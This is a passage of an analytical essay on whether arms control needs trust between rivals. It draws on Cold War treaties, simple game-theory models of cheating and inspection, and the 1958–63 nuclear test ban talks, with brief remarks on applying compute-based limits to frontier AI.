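# Whether arms control needs trust between rivals: Cold War agreements and the prospects for limits on advanced AI

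## What it means for arms control to need trust

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on their testing or use, between states that may fight each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere (1963), capped long-range missiles and missile defences (1972), and renounced a class of land-based missiles (1987). American leaders signed these agreements even though they planned on the assumption that the Soviets would cheat.

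Richard Nixon stated that assumption in 1969, while his administration was preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). "You must assume they will cheat," he told his advisers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. When one adviser asked whether the Soviets could neutralise the American means of checking on them, Richard Helms, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency, replied, "Sure, very easily." Nixon signed the first SALT agreements three years later. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, published while the 1987 missile treaty was still under discussion, cited a poll in which 65 percent of Americans also did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

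It is harder to establish what Moscow expected of Washington because, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out, historians have few Soviet documents. Soviet leaders certainly feared what foreign inspectors might learn. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) traces this fear to American military threats and to a worry that openness would undermine the Soviet system at home. The fear shows suspicion, but it does not prove that Moscow expected the Americans to break a treaty.

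### Three beliefs that share a name

Part of the quarrel over whether arms control needs trust is a quarrel over the word. People use it for at least three beliefs.

Trust in the strict sense is the belief that the other side intends to keep an agreement even if it could cheat unnoticed. Confidence in detection is the belief that cheating would come to light. Confidence in the other side's interest is the belief that complying serves it better than cheating would, given the likely response to cheating.

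If every American satellite and radar had stopped working in 1973, a president who still expected Soviet compliance would have had to rely on the Soviet Union's interest in complying or on trust. If the Soviets would also have gained from cheating secretly, only trust would have remained. In practice, beliefs about detection, interest and trust overlap. Detection mostly works through interest, because a cheater who expects to be caught, and expects the other side to respond, has less to gain. Interest can also be enough by itself, since a state with no use for a weapon won't build it even if nobody is watching and it feels no goodwill toward its rival.

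John F. Kennedy appealed to interest alone in his *American University Commencement* address of June 1963, saying that even the most hostile nations would keep "only those treaty obligations, which are in their own interest". Nixon defended the SALT agreements before Congress in much the same way. In remarks that the Nixon Foundation reprinted in *6 15 1972 RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), he denied asking for "blind faith" and argued that each side had a "vested interest" in keeping the bargain. Ronald Reagan's slogan "Trust, but verify" is confusing, since a government that trusted in the strict sense would not need to verify.

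*The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations* (Alecsandru, 2020), a doctoral thesis on American talks with Moscow, similarly distinguishes confidence, which comes from evidence, from trust, which concerns the other side's intentions where evidence is thin or ambiguous. Alecsandru also warns against inferring trust from cooperation. States may cooperate simply because it benefits them, so a signed treaty is not evidence that the parties trusted each other.

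### Shared interests, trust or opposed aims

The best-known theory of arms control gives trust almost no role. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defines arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" (quoted in Alecsandru) meant to make war less likely, to reduce its scope and violence if it comes, or to cut the political and economic costs of preparing for it. The definition covers confidence-building measures as well as agreed limits. These measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduce misunderstanding without restricting weapons. For Schelling and Halperin, the essential feature of arms control was that enemies recognise a common interest.

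Even hardened cold warriors granted that the superpowers had some interests in common. Robert Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that the new claim was that they had common interests in military policy itself, where the conflict looked sharpest. This claim depends on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages. If one side's weapons could not survive a first strike, its leaders might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them, and the other side, guessing this, might fire even earlier. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to want its enemy's retaliatory force to be safe, at least up to a point.

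On this account, a deal requires both governments to prefer it to what they expect without one, including the costs they would bear. Egel and Vaynman argue that states can and often do negotiate without trusting the other side to comply, as long as they judge that it sees benefits in cooperating.

Deborah Welch Larson, a political scientist, thinks that shared interests are often not enough to produce an agreement. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997), she defines a missed opportunity as a case where the parties failed to reach a deal that they would all have preferred to no deal. Her explanation is largely psychological. Leaders who distrust a rival misread its motives and dismiss its concessions, so the rival gets no chance to show good faith. One remedy is a series of small agreements that let each side test the other at limited risk. Larson's *Anatomy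 of Mistrust* (2000) applies the idea to five possible turning points in the Cold War and concludes that mutual distrust made the superpowers miss real chances to control the arms race. Such evidence is hard to interpret because a leader who rejects a deal nobody can check lacks both trust in the rival and confidence that cheating would be detected, and the record of the refusal will not always show which of the two mattered.

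Nicholas Wheeler goes further in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), arguing that leaders who meet face to face can form a personal bond so strong that they stop calculating the risk that the other will betray them. His leading example is the relationship between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Roundtable XI-4* (2019), by Jervis, Stein and colleagues, Janice Gross Stein objected that only one of the book's three cases produced both the bond and an agreement. As a counterexample, she pointed to Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel, who disliked each other intensely but made a peace that has lasted for decades. Wheeler answered that they needed American mediation to make peace, which is true, but mediation by a third country is not trust between the two leaders.

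A subtler version of the trust argument concerns verification, which means collecting evidence and judging from it whether the other side is complying. According to Alecsandru, the dominant American view in the Cold War was that verification could substitute for trust, so less trust called for more verification. Alecsandru argues instead that verification itself depends partly on trust. No treaty lets either side see everything, so leaders must decide which gaps in the evidence to accept, and they decide partly by how trustworthy the other side seems.

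This seems to be the main disagreement between the two camps, and the literature on verification partly supports both. In *Verification* (1985), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass accepted that no system can be guaranteed to detect every violation and proposed that a workable one must catch the militarily significant ones. A government can tolerate a gap in verification without any trust if the gap could hide nothing dangerous. But *Verification* also found a general tendency to use evidence to reinforce existing attitudes. A government that already thinks the worst of its rival may read an ambiguous radar as a violation, and adding sensors will not settle the dispute.

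Sceptics reject the premise that both camps share, that there is usually a worthwhile deal to be had. The fullest recent statement of this view is *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) by David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, which is what it means by "stability", while Russia and China are building up their militaries to replace it. In his view, they will therefore refuse any limit that would seriously constrain them, or sign it and look for an advantage. His main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. American officials hoped that leaving their own population exposed would dissuade Moscow from building large offensive forces, but the greatest build-up of Soviet missiles able to strike American forces came after the signing.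 Trachtenberg also cites the Soviet record of cheating and the strategist Colin Gray's maxim that arms control works best when states need it least. He would keep talking to Moscow and Beijing, but he would not negotiate limits with them.

Opposed political aims do not rule out a deal worth having. Schelling and Halperin required only that enemies both prefer some outcome to the alternative, not that they agree about the world order. Jervis notes that even the states fighting the Second World War refrained from using poison gas. In Trachtenberg's own account, Moscow used the ABM Treaty to slow American technology, so it had an interest in a limit, even if its motive was unfriendly. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States likewise used the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour, and the Soviet Union still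 signed the resulting treaty. The Soviet build-up after 1972 does show that the ABM Treaty disappointed American hopes, but showing that it was worthless would require knowing what both sides would have built without it.

Trachtenberg is more convincing when he insists that politics comes first. Jervis, who did not oppose arms control, criticised its theorists for dwelling on the dangers of particular weapons when conflicts of political interest cause most wars. He also thought the breakthroughs of the late 1980s owed more to change inside the Soviet Union than to clever negotiating ideas.

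### Weapons, verification and computing power

Nuclear treaties count warheads and launchers. A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes, and a launcher is the equipment that fires the missile carrying it, such as an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. Launchers are much easier to count from above, but one missile can carry several warheads, so the number of warheads can grow even when launchers are capped. George Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that the American and Soviet stockpiles once held about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia more recently. Because the Cold War arsenals were so large, hiding a few missiles would hardly have let either side escape retaliation.

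To gather evidence of compliance, states rely first on national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and listening posts that monitor the other country from outside its territory. In on-site inspections, the other side's inspectors visit declared or suspected facilities. These visits can reveal what a satellite cannot, but SIPRI's *Verification* judged their political and technical limits more serious than many in the West appreciated. Once the data are collected, someone has to decide whether they are reliable, whether they show a violation of the treaty's wording, and what to do about it. Alecsandru stresses that judging compliance is more political than technical.

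Inspection that proves compliance can also reveal secrets or targets, which scholars call the transparency–security trade-off. In Egel and Vaynman's example, inspectors checking that a military base holds no banned weapons may learn about its other capabilities, and that knowledge could make the base easier to attack later. Two governments can therefore both want a limit and still fail to find a form of inspection that proves compliance without revealing too much.

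Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same difficulties. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by using specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 300 years on a single chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, but about 12 days on 10,000 such chips. Negotiators could therefore count compute, roughly as Cold War negotiators counted launchers. However, compute measures what goes into a model and gives little direct information about what the model can do.

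### Four questions for each case

The disagreement about trust is partly a matter of evidence, and the same four questions apply to every historical case:

1. What did each side think that no agreement would cost it?
2. How could it check what the other side was doing?
3. How far did it trust the other side, in the strict sense?
4. What happened?

The harm from having no agreement is easy to overlook because it has to be forecast and may never happen. In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted by Perkovich, Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if each side built missile defences and the other built more missiles to overcome them, both would incur "colossal costs" and gain no substantial security. Fear of such harm can also fade. Alex Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's leaders show little interest in arms control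 largely because they no longer fear the consequences of failure as leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

The rival positions lead to different predictions. If arms control depends on interests, limits should appear when both sides fear what would happen without an agreement, and weaken when one side stops fearing it, whatever the leaders think of each other. If it depends on trust, agreements should follow when trust rises, even if the stakes and the means of checking compliance stay the same. The sceptics would expect any limits that rivals sign to make little difference to what they build.

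Signed treaties alone cannot show whether arms control needs trust. A historian who studies only successes will find satellites, frightened leaders and patient diplomats each time, but will miss the talks that collapsed despite having all three. The first big attempt at nuclear arms control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union countered with a plan that would have required the Americans to give up their arsenal immediately, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* by the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA). Neither plan took effect.

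The bias matters more for some claims than for others. One limit that held between governments that did not trust each other is enough to refute the claim that arms control always requires trust, but not Larson's argument, which is about agreements that distrust prevented and that therefore left no treaties to study.

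## How the cost of racing, inspection and trust substitute for one another

Schelling's shared interests and Larson's missed opportunities describe different situations, and a little game theory makes the difference precise. Suppose each of two rivals must choose either to restrain itself or to race, meaning to build weapons as fast as it can. Four letters stand for what the possible outcomes are worth to a government:

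- R: both sides restrain.
- T: it races while the other side restrains.
- P: both race, which is the no-agreement outcome.
- S: it restrains while the other side races.

R must be better than P, or there would be nothing to agree on. P must be better than S, because a government facing a racing rival would rather race too. Everything else depends on whether R is better than T. Nobody can measure these payoffs for a real government, so the numbers below are invented. They show the direction of each factor's effect and how the factors trade off.

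### When a government would rather not cheat

In an assurance game, R is higher than T, meaning that the government gains more from mutual restraint than from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped, perhaps because weapons are expensive and it has no use for a lead. Two such governments both prefer mutual restraint, and their only problem is that neither knows whether the other does too.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on this problem. In his theory, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a benign state prefers R to T, while a hostile state prefers T to R and would therefore exploit a partner that restrained itself. Trust, in the strict sense, is the probability that a state assigns to its counterpart being benign.

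Call that probability p, and assume that a benign counterpart will restrain itself and a hostile one will race. A benign government that restrains itself gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it races, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Restraint is the better choice when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the government would lose by racing against an honest partner, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what it would lose by restraining itself against a cheat, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the least trust needed:

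p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Suppose R = 3, T = 2, P = 0 and S = −4. The government loses 1 by racing needlessly and 4 by being cheated, so it needs a trust of 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, to hold back. In the simplest form of Larson's missed opportunity, two benign governments that are each 70 percent sure of the other will both race and get 0, though both could have had 3.

Either a more harmful race or better inspection can make up for a lack of trust. If mutual racing becomes more harmful, so that P falls from 0 to −3, being cheated is only 1 point worse than racing, and the threshold drops to 0.5. Inspection has the same effect if it gives enough warning to limit the harm of being cheated. If P stays at 0 and S rises from −4 to −1, the threshold is again 0.5.

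Leaders who fear the race itself have more reason to risk restraint than leaders who fear only the rival. The price of the weapons falls on whoever builds them, so it lowers both T and P. If that price is 3, the trust threshold drops to 0.2. But the rival's weapons may do harm whether or not the government has its own, and that harm lowers P and S by the same amount. With P = −3 and S = −7, the gap between them is still 4, and the government still needs a trust of 0.8.

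### Whether honest states can prove it

Trust can also change. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Both kinds of state lose equally when exploited, but only an untrustworthy one also gives up a gain by not exploiting others. Kydd counts Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s as such signals.

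Yoder and Haynes's payoffs illustrate how this works. A benign state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing while the other side holds back. A hostile state gets 1 and 2. Either type gets 0 if both sides race and −1 if it holds back while the other races. A single deal requires trust of 0.5, so trust of 0.25 is too low. The two sides could instead make a smaller deal first.

A hostile state that fakes restraint in the smaller first deal gives up 1 times that deal's size as a fraction of the main deal, whoever its partner is. It then has a 25 percent chance of fooling a benign partner in the main deal and gaining 2, which is worth 0.5 on average. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if the first deal is less than half the size of the main one. A benign state expects to lose 0.5 times the same fraction by restraining itself in the first deal, and to gain 0.5 from the cooperation that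 may follow, so it will accept any first deal up to the size of the main one. If the first deal is between half and the full size of the main one, benign states will therefore show restraint in it and hostile states will not.

Kydd, as quoted by Yoder and Haynes, concluded that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". That conclusion depends on how much a state gains by cheating. If fooling a partner were worth 5 instead of 2, a hostile state would fake restraint at a trust of 0.05 in any first deal that a benign state would accept, so the two-step procedure would not distinguish hostile states from benign ones.

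People also cooperate less than Kydd's theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the two-round game for money. They told each player the chance that the partner was benign (a third, a half or two thirds) and varied the stakes of the first round from a fifth to twice those of the second. Benign pairs cooperated most at intermediate stakes, as the theory implies. But when initial trust was low, they failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at those stakes. The behaviour of students playing for a dollar is weak evidence of how a cabinet would act. However, the experimenters deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall gives some support to Larson's view that distrust destroys deals that both sides want.

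### When each side would rather cheat

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government gains more from racing while its rival shows restraint (T) than from mutual restraint (R). If they face this choice only once, both race. Trust does not help here, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

Repetition changes this by giving each side something to lose. Suppose a cheater collects T for L periods, the detection lag, before the other side discovers the cheating and both race from then on. Governments also care somewhat less about the future than about the present, so let δ be the weight they give a payoff one period away relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now, and one two periods away counts for 81 percent.

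Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), the sum of R in every period after this discounting. Cheating is worth T over the first L periods and P over all the later ones, which comes to (T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ leaves the condition for compliance:

R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L.

The right side is a weighted average of the payoffs before and after discovery. The longer the lag, the more weight falls on T.

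Suppose each government receives R = 3 per period when both comply, T = 5 while it cheats undetected and P = 0 in an all-out race, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. If detection takes eight periods, cheating yields a discounted average of 2.85 per period, slightly less than the 3 from complying. If it takes nine, cheating yields 3.06, so the agreement holds only when detection takes eight periods or fewer. If an all-out race is much worse, with P = −5, the agreement can tolerate a lag of up to fifteen periods, because greater fear of a race compensates for slower inspection. Less patient governments need faster detection, and with δ = 0.8 and P = 0 the longest tolerable lag is four periods.

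Fearon (1998) derived an equivalent condition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The lag in his condition includes the time needed to detect a violation and to respond to it, so a government that spots a violation quickly but then argues about it for years still has a long lag.

So far the cheater has ended up in an even race. It might instead keep part of its head start, and then its payoff after discovery is higher than P. The other numbers stay as before:

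| Cheater's payoff per period after discovery | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| −5 (a ruinous race) | 15 periods |
| 0 (an even race) | 8 periods |
| 2 (a lasting lead worth less than the agreement) | 3 periods |
| 3 or more (a durable lead worth at least as much as the agreement) | none |

In the last row, a cheater gets 5 per period until it is discovered and at least 3 per period from then on, while complying yields 3 per period throughout. The cheater therefore gains from cheating even if it is discovered after one period, which is why it matters so much whether a lead in frontier AI would last.

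None of this requires trust in the strict sense. Each government knows that the other would cheat if it could do so unnoticed, and complies because the consequences of being caught would be too severe. But each must expect the other to make the same judgment, because if both expect a race, racing is the sensible response.

Fearon's main argument was that caring about the future can also delay agreement. Before two states can enforce a deal they have to choose one, and each may hold out for the version it prefers. Suppose one version splits a yearly benefit 70–30, the other splits it 30–70, and each side loses the equivalent of half that benefit for every year without an agreement. If the governments discount the future at 10 percent a year and don't settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of two and a half years. At 5 percent the delay is five years, because governments that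 value the future more will wait longer for a better deal. Tripling the loss, with the rate back at 10 percent, cuts the delay to about 13 months. A worse alternative to agreement therefore speeds up the bargaining as well as making the result easier to enforce.

Fearon also pointed out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over limits nobody could enforce. Serious talks therefore tend to concern weapons the parties can monitor, which makes monitoring look like less of an obstacle than it is.

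### What inspection gives away

Both games treat inspection as harmless to the state under inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the central mistake in most theories of arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a bargain between a state that might arm (the host) and a state that wants to stop it (the monitor). The host agrees not to arm, and the monitor offers it better terms in their dispute. Both avoid the burden of an arms race or a war, and that saving makes the better terms possible.

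The host's temptation is a secret weapons programme. In any period the programme may succeed, in which case everyone learns of the new weapons, or it may fail and the monitor may or may not notice. If the chance of success is 10 percent and the monitor catches 30 percent of the failures, cheating ends the deal with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 percent. A deal is possible if that probability, multiplied by the saving at stake, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of the programme. (The full condition also discounts whatever arrives in the next period.)

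Satellites and spies are sometimes good enough to meet this condition, and the result is what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If they are not, the host can open itself to inspectors, but it then faces the transparency–security trade-off. The monitoring must reveal enough to assure the monitor that the host is complying, but not so much that the monitor would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. No deal is possible if the monitor needs more access than the host can safely give.

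If inspection in an assurance game cuts the monitor's loss from being cheated from 4 to 1, it may also double the host's loss from 4 to 8, because the monitor now knows the host's weak points. In that case, the monitor needs a trust level of only 0.5 to cooperate, while the host needs 0.89.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off between transparency and security, some deal always exists, however strong the temptation to cheat. If inspectors could see everything immediately, a host that started arming would gain no head start from the agreement, because the monitor could respond as fast as it would have with no agreement. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the lag would be zero. But a lag near zero may require the most intrusive inspection, so the agreements most threatened by a durable lead are also the most likely to run into the trade-off.

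A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence that it is secretly arming. Coe and Vaynman prove in their appendix that, without a deal, a state keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming. Its intentions are already known, so it refuses only to protect its chances in a conflict.

The trade-off is worse for some weapons and countries than for others. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow. But turning that material into a bomb takes a small workshop and tests that can pass for conventional ones, so checking for it could mean searching many military bases. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover. The size of the limit also matters, because a few hidden warheads make much more difference between states allowed none than between states allowed a hundred each.

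### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three very different settings. The first was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had hidden so much of its nuclear and biological work that the United States could not confirm its disarmament from outside. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

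In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American leaders concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman infer that without the trade-off Iraq would have let the inspectors in and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about the inspectors is more convincing than their claim about the war, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for disarming him, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

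The interwar years allow a cleaner comparison, because the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in full view, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but nobody thought they mattered much.

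By contrast, conscription could enlarge an army quickly, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspection, which by both British and French accounts had worked in defeated Germany. Britain refused because it had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so. Its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". The United States similarly worried about Japan learning the state of American defences in the Philippines. The powers agreed no limits on land or air forces.

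The theory explains well which agreements the interwar powers signed, but less well how long those agreements lasted. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits after political changes at home, even though battleships had not become easier to hide.

Early in the Cold War, both superpowers saw that inspections could expose military secrets as well as violations. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I in 1972, after a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964. Intermediate-range missiles were mobile and hard to see from space, so the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the 1987 treaty on them. It then realised that it could not accept such inspections on its own territory, and negotiators later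 settled on narrower ones. One American idea was a sensor at a missile plant that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

This last case also shows a weakness in the argument. The change was partly technical, but Soviet opinion also changed. The Politburo decided that its generals were resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence, and that little of military value was at risk, even though Soviet factories held much the same secrets as before. Leaders may judge the danger of inspection partly by how much they want a treaty, or by how threatening the other side looks. If so, a "mild" trade-off may result from political change rather than independently cause agreement. To rule this out, a researcher would have to measure the danger before knowing how the talks ended.

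The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman reply that a modest number of false alarms would not alter their results, though they accept that more would make deals harder to sustain. Krass's ambiguous radar shows why false alarms matter. The three arms races they studied make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the share of arming that the trade-off caused is unknown.

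### Upheaval in the rival's politics

Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics for the scarcity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off rules out the inspections that would satisfy them. In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman gives a much larger role to domestic politics in the rival state. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader or public unrest makes that state's future policy harder to predict.

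Vaynman describes two ways uncertainty can help bring about arms control agreements, although political scientists usually associate it with conflict. States that were confident of each other's restraint may have relied on an informal understanding. When upheaval shakes that confidence, they hedge by writing the understanding down and adding light monitoring, such as exchanges of data. States that were sure the other would cheat had no agreement at all. Upheaval gives them a reason to risk one, but only with intrusive inspection.

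The assurance game can represent both. With the original payoffs, informal restraint requires trust of at least 0.8. If trust falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the understanding is in danger, but data exchanges that reduce the loss from being cheated from 4 to 2 preserve it by lowering the threshold to 0.67. If trust instead rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it is still too low for informal restraint, but inspections that reduce the loss to 1 lower the threshold to 0.5 and make a deal just possible.

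Vaynman says such an opportunity arises "without trust that the adversary is a good actor". That is true if trust means being convinced. But on Kydd's definition, going from 10 to 50 percent confidence in a rival is a large increase in trust, so the two disagree less than it sounds. Both would expect a state that half-trusts its rival to sign a treaty with strict inspection.

Some of the evidence is statistical. In the doctoral dissertation that grew into the book, Vaynman (2014) compiled data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. The kind of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations, as it should if the argument is right. The book's count of about 225 agreements since 1713 includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as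 the Treaty of Versailles. In such cases, losing a war can cause both the upheaval and the agreement, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of the upheaval from that of the defeat.

The 1987 missile treaty is the book's main case. That September, with the talks stalled, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks the advisers' doubts probably made the treaty possible. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, but there is little evidence of what they concluded.

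Vaynman's book accepts the transparency–security trade-off. Domestic upheaval cannot explain why the same governments limited battleships but not bombers in the same years, and the trade-off explains this better. Politics is more helpful in explaining why the first missile talks collapsed in 1983 but a treaty followed in 1987, because the missiles were as hard to watch as ever. Yet uncertainty about new leaders can't have been enough to produce that treaty, since the Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without one. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's rise in 1985 as different from those earlier successions. If the difference was what he did in office, then American officials were responding to evidence about Soviet intentions, and not merely to uncertainty.

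## The nuclear test ban talks, 1958–1963

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, but could not agree to stop testing them underground. As with battleships and bombers in the interwar years, the same governments agreed on one limit but not another. The main difference between the two limits was how easily an outsider could check compliance.

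The talks began because people were afraid of fallout. In 1954 the American "Bravo" test, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. In March 1958, just after a long series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Dwight Eisenhower suspected a publicity stunt. But he also complained that his own Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep testing, offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Before negotiating, he wanted scientists from both sides to work out whether anyone could police a ban, and they met in Geneva that July.

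### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The experts had little trouble finding ways to detect explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans, because such explosions produce sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. From a distance, a deep underground test may be detectable only as a tremor. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves as large as those from Rainier, a 1957 American test with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). Rainier was also the only underground nuclear test from which the experts had data, as Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

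The accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check which way the ground moved first. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake the rock slips, and the first wave lifts the ground at some stations and lowers it at others. But the wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, and then nobody can tell whether the ground rose or fell first.

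The experts settled on a British plan for about 170 monitoring posts around the world. They expected the posts to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle whether a government could veto a visit to its own territory.

Within months the Americans decided they had been too optimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, cited data from new tests in Nevada and told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at about zero.

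Part of the error lay in converting a bomb's yield into the size of its tremor. Romney's formula was

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. On this formula, a tremor of magnitude 4.75 meant a bomb of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the figure at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the local geology produced stronger signals. A network able to identify events of magnitude 4.75 would therefore have caught Soviet tests about an eighth as large as the Americans supposed.

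Soviet scientists rightly challenged the new American figures, but Burr and Montford report that the underlying work was so secret that no one found the mistake for years. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the reversal would look to Moscow like "a breach of faith".

### The big hole

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, made underground tests look much harder to detect. He calculated that if a bomb were set off in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker.

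Muffling would multiply whatever detection limit the experts agreed on. If Latter's factor of 300 was right, a network that could identify a five-kiloton explosion might miss a muffled one of 1,500 kilotons. An official panel thought the factor was nearer ten, in which case a muffled explosion of 50 kilotons could still escape identification. After being told that a muffled 100-kiloton test might look like half a kiloton, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

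The obvious objection to muffling a test was that a country would have to dig a huge cavity and hide the work. A ten-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere 124 metres across. When the Americans later planned a cavity for an experiment of only a tenth of a kiloton, they budgeted a year and $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales note that by 1965 the Americans had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

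Hans Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the Soviet delegation. Bethe recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would pay people to invent ways around it. The Americans considered this work ordinary prudence. The episode fits well with Larson's argument that distrust creates more distrust.

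The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues from the history of nuclear verification that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. According to the summary of her argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about monitoring AI, scientists can establish what instruments detect and what evasion would require, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the big hole needed to muffle an underground explosion would be easy to dig, and they treated any possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard the hole would be to dig and what would happen to a cheat who was caught.

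American officials were already arguing in March 1959 about how reliable a test ban's inspection system had to be. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, said that the United States would have to accept an "imperfect" system if the Soviet Union gave up its veto over inspections, since the aim was a reasonable level of deterrence. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that this was a "new concept". Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. Better seismographs could have narrowed this disagreement, but Herter and McCone would still have had to decide how much risk to take.

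### A moratorium without inspectors

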